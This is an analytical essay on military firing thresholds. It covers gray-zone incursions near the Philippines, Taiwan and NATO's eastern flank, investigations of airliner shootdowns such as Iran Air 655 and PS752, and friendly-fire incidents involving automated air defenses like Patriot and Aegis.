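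The Philippines has a defense treaty with the United States that applies to an "armed attack". On 31 May 2024 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said publicly that if a willful act killed a Filipino, it would be very close to an act of war. *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than three weeks later, Chinese crews rammed and boarded a Philippine Navy inflatable boat near Second Thomas Shoal and damaged it with knives and axes. A Philippine sailor lost a thumb, but nobody died, and Manila did not call it an armed attack. It is unclear whether the Chinese crews had Marcos's statement in mind, and a fight with axes could easily have killed a Filipino.

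The two governments agreed in July 2024 to reduce tensions at that shoal. China then shifted its pressure to Scarborough Shoal, where its coast guard more than doubled its presence in 2025. In August of that year, a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard cutter collided there during a confrontation with Philippine vessels. Nobody had fired, but maneuvering ships this close together can kill people.

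China has also moved outward around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Lin and colleagues report a record 1,380 Chinese government vessels in the contiguous zone, the belt just outside the territorial sea, in 2025. Only 89 entered the territorial sea, down from 129 in 2023.

### Flights near Taiwan

Taiwan expects aircraft to identify themselves in its air defense identification zone, which is mostly outside national airspace. Entering the zone does not by itself justify firing. Lin and colleagues counted 3,764 entries by Chinese military aircraft in 2025, 22 percent more than in 2024.

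The older boundary was the median line, an unofficial divide down the middle of the Taiwan Strait. Global Taiwan Institute's *Redefining First Strike* (2022) counts only four Chinese incursions across it between 1954 and 2020. Jamestown Foundation's *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan’s Airspace 2024* gives 953 crossing flights in 2021 and 3,070 in 2024. According to TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?*, Taiwan can only monitor aircraft that cross the line unless they enter its national airspace, where it may intercept them. China has thus erased a limit that both sides had observed for decades, without any single flight giving Taiwan grounds to shoot.

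Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*, reports that China halved its flights near Taiwan in the first half of 2026 and sent more coast guard patrols. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, counts 72 coast guard incursions so far this year and 294 flights around the island in November, the most in any month of 2026 but 27 percent fewer than a year earlier. A coast guard ship on what Beijing calls a law-enforcement patrol is harder to treat as an attacker than a bomber is.

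Taiwan's threshold for firing used to be very high. According to Taipei Times (2020), a pilot could shoot back only after the other side had fired and the ministry had given permission. On 5 October 2022 the defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told legislators that Taiwan would now "view any crossing of aircraft or vessels as a first strike". Taipei Times (2022) reported that Chiu confirmed this meant any kind of Chinese aircraft but did not say what the response would be. Two weeks later Chiu qualified the statement. Taipei Times (2022) reported that Taiwan would not "shoot on sight" and would treat an intruder as hostile only if it ignored warnings.

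At 5:44 on the morning of 17 January 2026, a Chinese surveillance drone entered the territorial airspace of Pratas, a remote group of islands that Taiwan garrisons. It left at 5:48, after Taiwan's forces issued a radio warning. The drone stayed too high for the garrison's weapons, according to Taipei Times (2026). Su Tzu-yun, an analyst at a government-funded institute in Taiwan, told the paper that China was testing Taiwan's rules of engagement. The drone was a WZ-7, which can fly at 18 kilometers, while the garrison's Stinger missiles reach about 4 kilometers, according to a later article in Taipei Times (2026).

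The flight was a first strike under Taiwan's 2022 wording, but Taiwan responded with a radio call and a condemnation because the garrison had no weapon that could hit the drone. An opponent could reasonably conclude that Taiwan would fire at Pratas only on aircraft flying below about 4 kilometers.

### Drones and jets over NATO's eastern edge

Around 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, and Polish and Dutch jets shot down several of them. Three days later Romanian F-16s followed a Russian drone that spent about 50 minutes in Romanian airspace. The pilots could have fired but judged the risk to people on the ground too high. On 19 September three Russian MiG-31 fighters flew in Estonian airspace for 12 minutes, and Italian F-35s escorted them away. Russia denied that the MiGs had left international airspace.

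The three replies differed, but they were also replies to different intruders. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, said a few days later that the alliance decides whether to fire in real time, based on intelligence about an aircraft's intent and weapons and the risk it poses. Under that standard, Russia could not know exactly what would draw fire, but neither could the crews until an intrusion was under way.

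It is hard to say which of these incursions Russia intended. Some drones probably strayed, since both sides in the war in Ukraine jam navigation signals. In May 2026 Romanian pilots on a NATO mission shot down a stray drone over Estonia, and it turned out to be Ukrainian.

Romania passed a law in 2025 that allowed its forces to shoot down drones in its airspace, but they did not use it for more than a year, while drones kept arriving. ABC News' *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions* (2026) reports at least 19 entries in 2026 and 50 cases since 2022 of drones or fragments on Romanian soil. In May 2026 a drone hit an apartment block in Galati and injured a mother and child.

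On 24 July a Romanian F-16 pilot shot down a drone over an uninhabited area, the first such shootdown since the invasion of Ukraine began, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Romania Shoots Down Drone in Its Airspace for First Time, Says President* (2026). Two more followed in two days, the last over the Black Sea by jets under NATO's operational command (McNeil and Ghirda, *Romania scrambles F-16 jets and downs a suspected Russian drone*, 2026). Romania expelled a Russian diplomat, and Moscow denied sending drones there and promised to respond to the expulsion.

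Radu Tudor, a Romanian military analyst, told ABC News that NATO had probably held back until then for fear of escalation. If Tudor is right, the law had changed what Romanian pilots were allowed to do, but in practice the threshold for firing did not change until someone was hurt.

### Why it matters that nobody is aboard

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an RQ-4, a large American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Tehran said it had entered Iranian airspace, and Washington said it had not. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites and then called them off. He said the strikes would have killed about 150 people, which was not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. The United States imposed new sanctions and, according to press accounts, carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers.

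An Iranian commander said that Iran had chosen not to shoot at an American patrol plane flying nearby with about 35 people aboard, and Trump publicly thanked Iran for that. Both governments treated the presence of a crew as the threshold. Even so, by Trump's own account, the strikes were minutes away.

Uncrewed craft therefore make both intruding and shooting less risky. In the earlier example, suppose the intruder sends a drone whose loss counts as 5 units instead of 20. Each mile inside 22 now brings an expected loss of half a unit and still gains 1, so the intruder should send the drone all the way in. Keeping the line secret, which held off a crewed plane, does not keep the drone out. The defender can also fire with less fear of starting a war.

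A drone also lets its sender stay behind the line. Taiwan News reported that soon after Chiu's statement, a Taiwanese legislator raised the case of a warship that waits at the edge of territorial waters and launches a drone across. Chiu agreed that the drone's flight would count as a first strike, but that leaves open whether Taiwan could act against the ship.

A drone's ownership can also be unclear. In August 2022, small civilian-type drones harassed Taiwanese soldiers on Erdan, an islet near the Chinese coast, and Chinese media mocked the soldiers for throwing rocks at them. Taiwan's military announced that it would respond to such a drone by firing warning flares, reporting it, trying to drive it off and finally shooting it down. On 1 September it shot one down. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, China responded by announcing tighter rules for civilian drones, which suggests that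 shooting at a drone with no admitted owner carries little risk.

A drone can use up a defender's resources even if nobody shoots it down. On 12 November 2026, presumed Chinese drones flew between Taiwan and the Japanese island of Yonaguni, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, and Japan scrambled crewed fighters, according to Wu (2026) of the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

### Four replies and what they cost

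**Keeping the threshold secret or vague** can hold an opponent farther back. The United States censors its conditions for firing on aircraft for this reason, and Taiwan published its line in 2022 but not how it would respond to a crossing. However, a secret line can deter only those who have guessed that it exists. A foreign pilot who is lost, or whose commander has misjudged the risk, may not learn of it until a missile is fired. Governments also find it harder to defend a shot under a rule they never announced.

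**Varying the response** disrupts an opponent's planning. The Global Taiwan Institute argued in 2022 that if a colonel could decide instead of the president's office, Taiwan would react faster and China could no longer count on a slow, symmetrical reply. But one colonel's surprising choice might make Taiwan look like the aggressor and lose it the American support it depends on. Varied responses also make it harder for a defender's own units to predict each other.

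Non-lethal steps, such as Taiwan's use of flares and jamming guns, give a crew options besides firing or watching. Taiwan's National Defence Report 2025 sets out a four-step procedure of identification and monitoring, alert and notification, safety confirmation, and defensive firing, according to OODA Loop's *Taiwan sets out new rules outlining when troops can shoot down drones*. Each step takes time, though, and an intruder can learn from a published sequence how many warnings to expect before it has to leave.

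Poland moved its threshold for firing this autumn. Polish pilots previously had to identify an intruder by sight. In late September the deputy defense minister, Cezary Tomczyk, announced a change to "positive identification" from radar and other data, such as speed, altitude, flight path and the lack of a friendly transponder reply. He said that fast jet drones and cruise missiles leave very little time to react, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland changes rules of engagement for firing on foreign aircraft* (2026). The new rules took effect on 1 October and also allow the use of information from Ukraine, the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026) reported.

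Tomczyk said that Poland had mostly reserved such powers for war or a state of emergency, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). In peacetime the airspace is full of civilian planes, which could be mistaken for threats. Poland guards against this by requiring several signs at once, so a missing transponder reply or an odd route is not enough by itself.

A government that changes its threshold for firing and then does not enforce it may be worse off than before, because the opponent learns to discount its next announcement. Taiwan took this risk in 2022. In March 2024, Chiu repeated that the armed forces would treat an intrusion as if China had launched a strike (Taipei Times, 2024). Less than two years later, the drone flew over Pratas.

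### If the threshold is in software

Human crews are unpredictable without meaning to be, because they get tired, read the same radar picture differently and sometimes call headquarters when they don't have to. A program that always gives the same output for the same readings lacks this variation, so an opponent can work out which readings make it fire.

If the hidden line between 12 and 22 miles in the earlier example is now fixed in software, an intruder can locate it with drones. If the system fires at a drone sent to 17 miles, the line is farther out, and if it does not, the line is closer in. Each flight halves the uncertainty, so five flights locate the line to within about a third of a mile, with two or three drones lost on average. The intruder may lose none if the system reveals the line earlier, for instance by switching on a targeting radar at a fixed distance before it fires.

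The intruder's findings would also apply at every other site running the same software with the same settings, so it could probe a remote island and use the result near a capital. It could exploit a rule that requires several signs of hostility, like Poland's, in the same way if a machine applied the rule with a fixed count. The intruder would work out which signs matter and show one fewer than the rule requires.

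A programmer could have the system set a new firing threshold at random for each encounter, which would make probing useless. But the system would then sometimes fire at an aircraft for behavior it would have let pass the day before. That is very hard to reconcile with self-defense, which allows force only when necessary. Randomness is easier to justify in choices where every option is lawful, such as when to switch on a jammer or which warning to send. Changing the settings often would also help, though someone has to test each change before crews can rely on it.

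However, the difficulty Schelling described was making a threat believable, and a machine that is certain to fire does that. For a line that a state really would fight over, such as a missile attack on one of its ships, predictability probably deters better than doubt.

Gray-zone pressure targets lines that a state declares firmly but would not go to war over. If Pratas had had a longer-range automated battery that applied the 2022 statement literally, it would have fired at the drone on 17 January as soon as the drone crossed the line. Taiwan's minister had promised in 2022 that warnings would come first, so a programmer would have needed to know about that qualification as well as the rule.

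## Why do air defenses on alert shoot down airliners?

An airliner can meet an air-defense crew's criteria for firing without anyone aboard knowing those criteria exist. The pilots follow a published route and talk to air traffic controllers, while the air-defense crew sees a symbol on a screen and may be expecting an attack. Official investigators have published detailed timelines of two such shootdowns, over the Strait of Hormuz in 1988 and near Tehran in 2020. Both air-defense crews had rules meant to keep them from firing on a civilian plane.

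### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and Iranian fighters. The Vincennes shot down the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the U.S. Department of Defense investigation.

The ship's crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas eight days earlier, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. Under the guidance for ships in the Gulf, suicide attack was the most serious threat and would probably come from a craft that seemed to be behaving normally, so a normal flight path was weak evidence that an aircraft was harmless.

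The rules of engagement required positive identification before a ship declared an aircraft hostile and fired. The only exception was for an aircraft that committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. However, a separate directive told crews to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The timeline, in local time, runs as follows:

- **10:17.** The Airbus takes off, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar finds it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator gives it the "assumed enemy" label.
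- **10:19.** The Vincennes begins warning the aircraft by radio.
- **10:20.** An operator briefly sees a military transponder code that Iranian F-14s use. He announces a possible F-14, and others in the control room repeat it.
- **10:21.** At 28 miles, Captain William Rogers tells his superior in Bahrain that he will fire on the F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away. The superior agrees but tells him to warn it first. An officer stands up and says it may be a commercial plane, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him.
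- **10:22.** The aircraft passes 20 miles. Rogers waits, because it is giving off no radar signals.
- **10:23.** A petty officer starts reporting that the aircraft is descending.
- **10:24:05.** Rogers turns the firing key. Two missiles leave 17 seconds later and hit the plane eight miles from the ship, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed. To aim the other, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

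### What the tapes showed

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that recorded its radar tracks and the buttons that many of the operators pressed. Navy analysts compared these recordings with what the crew had said.

| | Crew's reports and recollections | Ship's tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A military code linked to F-14s | Only code 6760, in the mode that airliners use |
| Altitude at firing | About 7,800 feet and falling | Over 12,000 feet and rising |
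| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Course | Veering into an attack position | Steady, inside a 20-mile-wide airway and about 3 miles from its center |

The false transponder code probably came from a setting on a separate console. The operator had pointed the console's signal at the airfield to question the Airbus, then left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. Unusual air conditions carried signals a long way that morning, so a reply from a military plane on the runway may have reached the ship.

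The reported descent is harder to explain. Fogarty's team consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the petty officer believed the plane was an F-14, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the plane's distance, which was falling, as its altitude. At least one recollection of 7,800 feet matches the plane's height 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as it fell toward the sea. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, and the officer advising him did not check the readout on his own console.

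The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much these errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought none of the errors was critical. He wrote that Rogers could suspect the contact until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". He argued that even without the F-14 report, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

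If Crowe was right, the directive had in practice reversed the rules of engagement. The rules required evidence that an aircraft was hostile, but the crew had to find evidence within a few minutes that it was not. Crist ordered a correction to the directive, and Fogarty recommended no change to the rules.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away and by then under Rogers's tactical command, was tracking the same plane and had evidence that it was civilian. Two of its crew recalled identifying it as one of the regular flights that sailors called "Haj" flights. The frigate's captain saw that the plane was climbing, was emitting no radar signals and was not on course to come close to his ship, so he judged it no threat. He was in an easier position than Rogers, because the plane was not heading for him.

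The Vincennes carried an airline timetable too. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked it and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the plane was late.

The warnings did not work either. Five of the nine went out on a military frequency that airliners do not use. The three that the Vincennes sent on the civilian emergency frequency addressed an unknown aircraft by course and speed, so pilots had to guess whether the warnings were meant for them. Fogarty thought the Iranian pilot was probably too busy climbing and talking to controllers to be listening. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO (1989), found the crew qualified and saw no sign that they were unfit to fly. The ship's guidance was to follow radio calls by locking on with a targeting radar, which airliners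 normally have no equipment to detect.

Some of the crew's errors also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that Crowe had first described the plane as diving and outside its air corridor. Fogarty later found that it was climbing and was inside the corridor.

### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. It then waited for a counterattack while leaving its airspace open to civilian flights.

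At about 04:00 local time the military raised its alert level and took control of departures from civilian controllers. An airliner could start its engines only after the air-defense network had identified and cleared it. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) says the change was meant to keep air-defense crews from targeting civilian flights by mistake. The military cleared the Ukrainian Boeing 737 before 06:00, and the plane received permission to take off at 06:10.

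One of the missile units guarding Tehran had recently moved, and its crew had failed to realign the system with north, so everything it detected appeared 107 degrees out of place (105 in later accounts). At 06:13:56 the operator saw a target at a bearing of 250 degrees that seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. It was the Boeing, which was actually at 143 degrees, climbing away from the airport on its normal route with its transponder working.

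At 06:14:21 the operator tried to report the target to the coordination center, but the message did not get through. He decided the target was a threat and fired 20 seconds after the call. Iranian procedure forbade operators to fire without an order when they could not reach the center. The missile exploded near the plane. The radar still showed the target moving, so the operator fired again at 06:15:11. The plane caught fire and crashed at 06:18:23, killing all 176 people aboard.

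In American terms the unit was under centralized control, so the operator needed approval from headquarters to fire. He heard nothing and fired anyway. The sequence from detection to launch took 45 seconds, so following the rule would have meant watching what he believed was an incoming attack and doing nothing. Military planners should expect some operators to break such a rule.

Iranian investigators describe a chain of four failures: the misalignment, the lost message, the wrong identification and the launch without approval. Their final report named the missile launches and the detonation of the first warhead near the aircraft as the cause of the crash, according to AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021).

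A Canadian government team thought this put too much blame on one man. Its report, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, argues that such a large misalignment should have been obvious to the unit's commanders, who would normally have been comparing its radar picture with others. Nine flights had left the same airport earlier that morning, and the unit had very likely been in contact with its command about some of them. The team also thought a working radar of this type, used properly, should let an operator tell a large airliner from a cruise missile.

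The report's section on *Command and Control Failures* adds that the center coordinating civil and military flights had radar data and flight information for the Boeing. Iran has not explained the missile unit's relationship to that center. So the military had cleared the plane to fly, but nobody outside Iran knows whether anyone told the crew that shot it down.

### Four other shootdowns

The record is thinner for the other cases, partly because the governments responsible denied them at first or still do.

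| Flight and deaths | Alert | Control of fire | Identification evidence | Link to command | Time available | Airspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air 007, 1983 (269) | High; an American spy plane had flown nearby that night | Ground commanders ordered the fighter pilot to fire | Off-course radar track; the pilot saw its lights | Working | Over two hours in all, but only minutes before it left Soviet airspace | Closed; the plane had strayed from an open route |
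| Siberia Airlines 1812, 2001 (78) | None; Ukrainian live-fire exercise | Launch at a target drone | The missile homed on the wrong target | No known failure | No urgency | Open on the plane's route |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 (298) | War in eastern Ukraine | Not public | Probably the launch vehicle's own radar | Not public | Probably a few minutes | Open above 32,000 feet; the plane was at 33,000 |
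| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 (38 of 67) | Ukrainian drones near Grozny | Not public | Not public | Disputed | Not public | Open until after the plane was hit, according to Azerbaijan |

The Soviet pilot who shot down Korean Air 007 never called it on the emergency frequency. He fired bursts from his cannon as a warning, but the shells were not tracers, so the Korean crew probably could not see them. A UN investigation in 1993 found that Soviet commanders had assumed the plane was an American reconnaissance aircraft and had not made every effort to check.

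A Dutch court convicted three men in absentia in 2022 for their part in destroying Malaysia Airlines 17 with a Russian Buk missile. Investigators have never publicly identified the crew that launched it.

On 9 October 2025 President Vladimir Putin told President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan that two Russian missiles aimed at Ukrainian drones had exploded about ten meters from Flight 8243. The damaged plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan. Earlier that year the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published a letter, supposedly from the commander of the missile crew, saying the order to fire had come by telephone over a poor connection. Nobody has publicly confirmed it.

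### Alert, rules and expectation

In five of the six cases, the people who fired were expecting an enemy in the air. The exception, the Ukrainian exercise, was more a failure of range safety than of judgment. A crew on alert has been told that an attack is likely, so it more readily sees an ambiguous contact as an attack, even though the contact itself is no different.

Crews or commanders also broke or bypassed the rules in several of these cases. The operator near Tehran fired without permission, and the Soviet commanders skipped steps for dealing with a lost plane. But Fogarty found that Rogers applied the right rules correctly on the Vincennes. On the information Rogers had, the exception for hostile intent allowed him to fire without identifying the aircraft. Training crews to obey the rules would have helped near Tehran but probably not on the Vincennes.

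These patterns come only from cases that ended in a shot, which is a serious weakness. Crews on alert routinely track airliners in open airspace without firing. Around 160 airliners crossed eastern Ukraine on the same day as Malaysia Airlines 17. In the month before the Vincennes fired, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, two of them to commercial aircraft, and shot down none of the aircraft they challenged. Broken procedures may be just as common when no one fires, but investigators don't look for them then. Studying only airliner shootdowns also leaves out cases in which a crew held fire too long, as on the Stark.

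Warning an aircraft instead of firing on it can also cause harm. On 8 June 1988 the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing in Dubai and told it to turn. The pilot obeyed and nearly hit another airliner.

### The missing gate

Every airliner except the Korean one was in airspace that the authorities had left open. No published weapons control status depends on whether civilian planes are still flying. Military commanders set the status, while a civil authority normally decides where airliners may fly, and either can act without the other.

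Air defenses in an area could stay at weapons hold against aircraft until someone confirmed that civilian traffic had gone, with crews keeping the right of self-defense. This would have been easy to arrange in Tehran, since the military could already veto every departure and had nearly two hours between raising the alert and the Ukrainian crew's request to start engines. It checked planes one at a time instead of grounding them all. A few hours before the crash, the FAA had barred American airlines from Iranian airspace.

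Governments have reasons not to close their airspace. Airlines pay to fly over a country, and a government that closes its airspace admits that it does not fully control it. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace over its eastern war zone, but Ukraine had restricted only the lower levels. Closing airspace also takes time. On 11 September 2001, American controllers needed more than two hours to land about 4,500 aircraft.

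No single government could have closed all the airways over the Gulf. Eighteen airways covered at least half of the navigable water, and about 1,775 airline flights passed through one control center in a week. The United States could not close another country's airways, and an enemy might keep them busy to shelter its own aircraft. Fogarty suggested new routes and asked that, in the meantime, airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing, since at that height they would have looked much less like attackers.

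Closing airspace can also make a lost airliner look more dangerous. Soviet commanders took the Korean plane for a spy plane partly because airliners were not allowed where it was flying.

### Would a machine have held fire?

The shootdown during the Ukrainian exercise would have been the easiest to prevent. Software that destroyed any missile leaving the exercise zone would have saved the airliner without having to identify anything.

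A lock requiring a code from the coordination center would have prevented both missile launches near Tehran. However, an enemy could disable such a launcher by jamming the link. Iran had already accepted that drawback in its procedure, which forbade firing without contact with the center, so the lock would only have enforced an existing rule.

Software that judged the threat from the unit's own radar would have been much less reliable, because the radar would have shown the same target approaching from the wrong direction. A list of cleared flights could have exposed the mistake. Turning a radar picture changes bearings but not distances, so the software would have found one airliner missing and an unexplained target at exactly the same range. That should be enough to stop a launch and call for a check.

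The result is less certain for Malaysia Airlines 17. A launcher's friend-or-foe equipment looks for friendly military replies, which an airliner does not send, so a machine that treated a missing reply as hostile would have fired. A civilian transponder receiver, with an instruction to hold fire on anything broadcasting as an airliner, would probably have prevented the launch, though an attacker could then broadcast the same signal.

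Requiring approval from higher commanders would not have saved Korean Air 007, because higher commanders ordered the shootdown. A machine programmed to shoot intruders that were about to escape would also have fired. Only a different rule, such as a ban on firing at an unidentified aircraft that was not attacking, would have protected the plane.

On the Vincennes, the software would not assign a targeting radar until the right officer had completed the authorization. That officer kept pressing the wrong button, and one operator pressed the request button more than 20 times while waiting. The software checked that the crew had followed the steps in order, then allowed them to fire on an airliner.

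A machine reading the ship's own data would not have mistakenly reported a descent or a military code. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone. One of the ship's automatic identification rules labeled aircraft "assumed enemy" only if they were flying between 1,150 and 2,200 knots, at least three times as fast as the Airbus.

Suppose a programmer had coded the instruction that Rogers gave and his superior approved, which was to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The Airbus came from Iran, kept closing, did not respond to the warnings and did not turn. A machine following that instruction would have had accurate inputs and still fired more than a minute before Rogers did. Rogers waited because the lack of radar emissions from the aircraft bothered him, and the instruction did not mention emissions.

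## What happens when engagement rules are set inside automated air defenses?

Some rules of engagement already run as software. The automatic identification rules aboard the Vincennes were an early case. Warships and missile batteries now have settings that let them fire automatically unless a person stops them. These systems have shot down missiles that a slower defense would have missed, but they have also contributed to crews shooting down their own side's jets, most recently on the cruiser Gettysburg.

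### Conditions set in advance

Crews on ships with the Aegis combat system can enter if-then rules called doctrine statements. The Navy keeps the real ones secret, but an invented example might read: if a contact is within 15 miles, below 500 feet, closing on the ship faster than 450 knots and not answering the friend-or-foe challenge, engage it. The same conditions could instead trigger an alert, or a recommendation to fire that an operator has to approve. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes crews inserting doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". The crew chooses which statements are active and can block firing altogether.

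A programmed statement that ends in "engage" combines decisions that rules of engagement normally keep separate. It sets the criteria for treating a target as hostile, works like a weapons control status, and uses someone's engagement authority. Whoever approves it makes all three decisions before any target appears, possibly hours before.

The Patriot, the US Army's main long-range air-defense missile system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies a track and an operator must approve the launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator intervenes, for example with the "engage hold" order. Automatic mode is meant mainly for ballistic missiles, which leave an operator very little time to approve a launch.

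Close-in guns give people even less to do. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry, can find, track and fire at objects about a mile away on its own, and the crew's main control is a hold-fire button. The gun selects targets by how they move, without identifying them as friendly or hostile. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had launched to confuse missiles. Some of the rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

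### The Tornado that looked like a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado descending to its base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. With about a minute to decide, they sent a friend-or-foe challenge, got no reply and fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

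Those rules let the crew fire at an anti-radiation missile, but the computer's criteria determined what counted as one. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and a jet starting its descent met them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought they should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria might have missed a missile that intelligence officers did not expect Iraq to have, but the broad ones put any returning jet without a working transponder at risk.

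The board concluded that a reply from the Tornado's transponder in Mode 4, the encrypted friend-or-foe code, would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The transponder had passed its ground check but had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Every coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. It was therefore operating autonomously in the older sense of the term.

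The crew had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The British published a procedure for aircraft whose friend-or-foe equipment had failed, but a crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its equipment with a controller after takeoff, and that Tornado cockpits warn of every type of failure.

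### A Navy jet and a few false alarms

Eleven days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. By later accounts, the computer was in automatic mode while the launchers were on standby. An officer ordered the launchers switched to "ready", apparently without meaning to fire, and the computer fired.

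The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed both cases and a third in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The full report is secret, and the board cautioned in its public summary that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It still identified several general failings. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defense units also shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".

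The board also criticized Patriot's automation. The system's operating procedure was "largely automatic", and operators learned to trust the software. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even an accurate classifier will give unreliable warnings. A classifier that mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms over the whole campaign alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. At one mistake in 1,000 sorties, there would be 41 false alarms, and more than four warnings in five would be wrong. In a heavy attack, nearly all of the same classifier's warnings would be right, so crews trained for a heavy attack would trust it far too much in Iraq.

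The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, repairing the friend-or-foe system and setting up safe return corridors for aircraft. The American military later moved to a newer encrypted code, Mode 5, which both the Gettysburg and its strike group's jets carried in 2024.

### The night aboard the Gettysburg

In *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), Wing Commander Dhruv Shukla of the Indian Air Force reconstructed the shootdown from the Navy's redacted report. The Gettysburg ran missile defense for the strike group, while the fighters defending the group answered to a different commander aboard the carrier Truman. The Gettysburg had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, TWZ reports.

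The Gettysburg also had known faults in three systems that identify friendly aircraft: its friend-or-foe equipment, the Link 16 data link (which ships and aircraft use to share their positions), and a network that pools radar data between units. According to the log, the friend-or-foe equipment failed an average of eleven times a day in the previous week. The strike group did not know about these failures, although its standing orders required working equipment. The Gettysburg's crew had only a few printed slides from the briefing for that day's strike, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters.

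The main events, in Greenwich Mean Time, were these:

- **18:15.** The Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16. The link comes back just after 21:00, according to Air Force Times.
- **18:17.** The strike aircraft launch.
- **About 20:00.** As the Houthis respond, the group switches some strike jets and tankers to defending the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, is surprised and calls his superiors to voice concern.
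- **21:51.** The last strike aircraft lands. Defensive fighters, tankers and a radar plane are still in the air, but watchers on the Gettysburg come to believe that every friendly aircraft is back.
- **Before 23:23.** A new watch takes over in the ship's control room, unaware that the friend-or-foe system is faulty, according to The Washington Times. The ship reduces its radar coverage so that its helicopter can land.
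- **23:23.** The ship detects two approaching contacts. They are Super Hornets coming in to land, but the ship's displays show them as unknown.
- **23:24.** The Gettysburg announces by radio that it is engaging and fires the first SM-2. The leading jet is at 2,000 feet and has already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers.
- **About 40 seconds later.** The ship fires at the second jet, five nautical miles behind. The missile passes one or two plane lengths behind it.

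Air Force Times puts both launches between 23:25 and 23:26. In either version, the crew had at most about three minutes between detecting the jets and firing the first missile.

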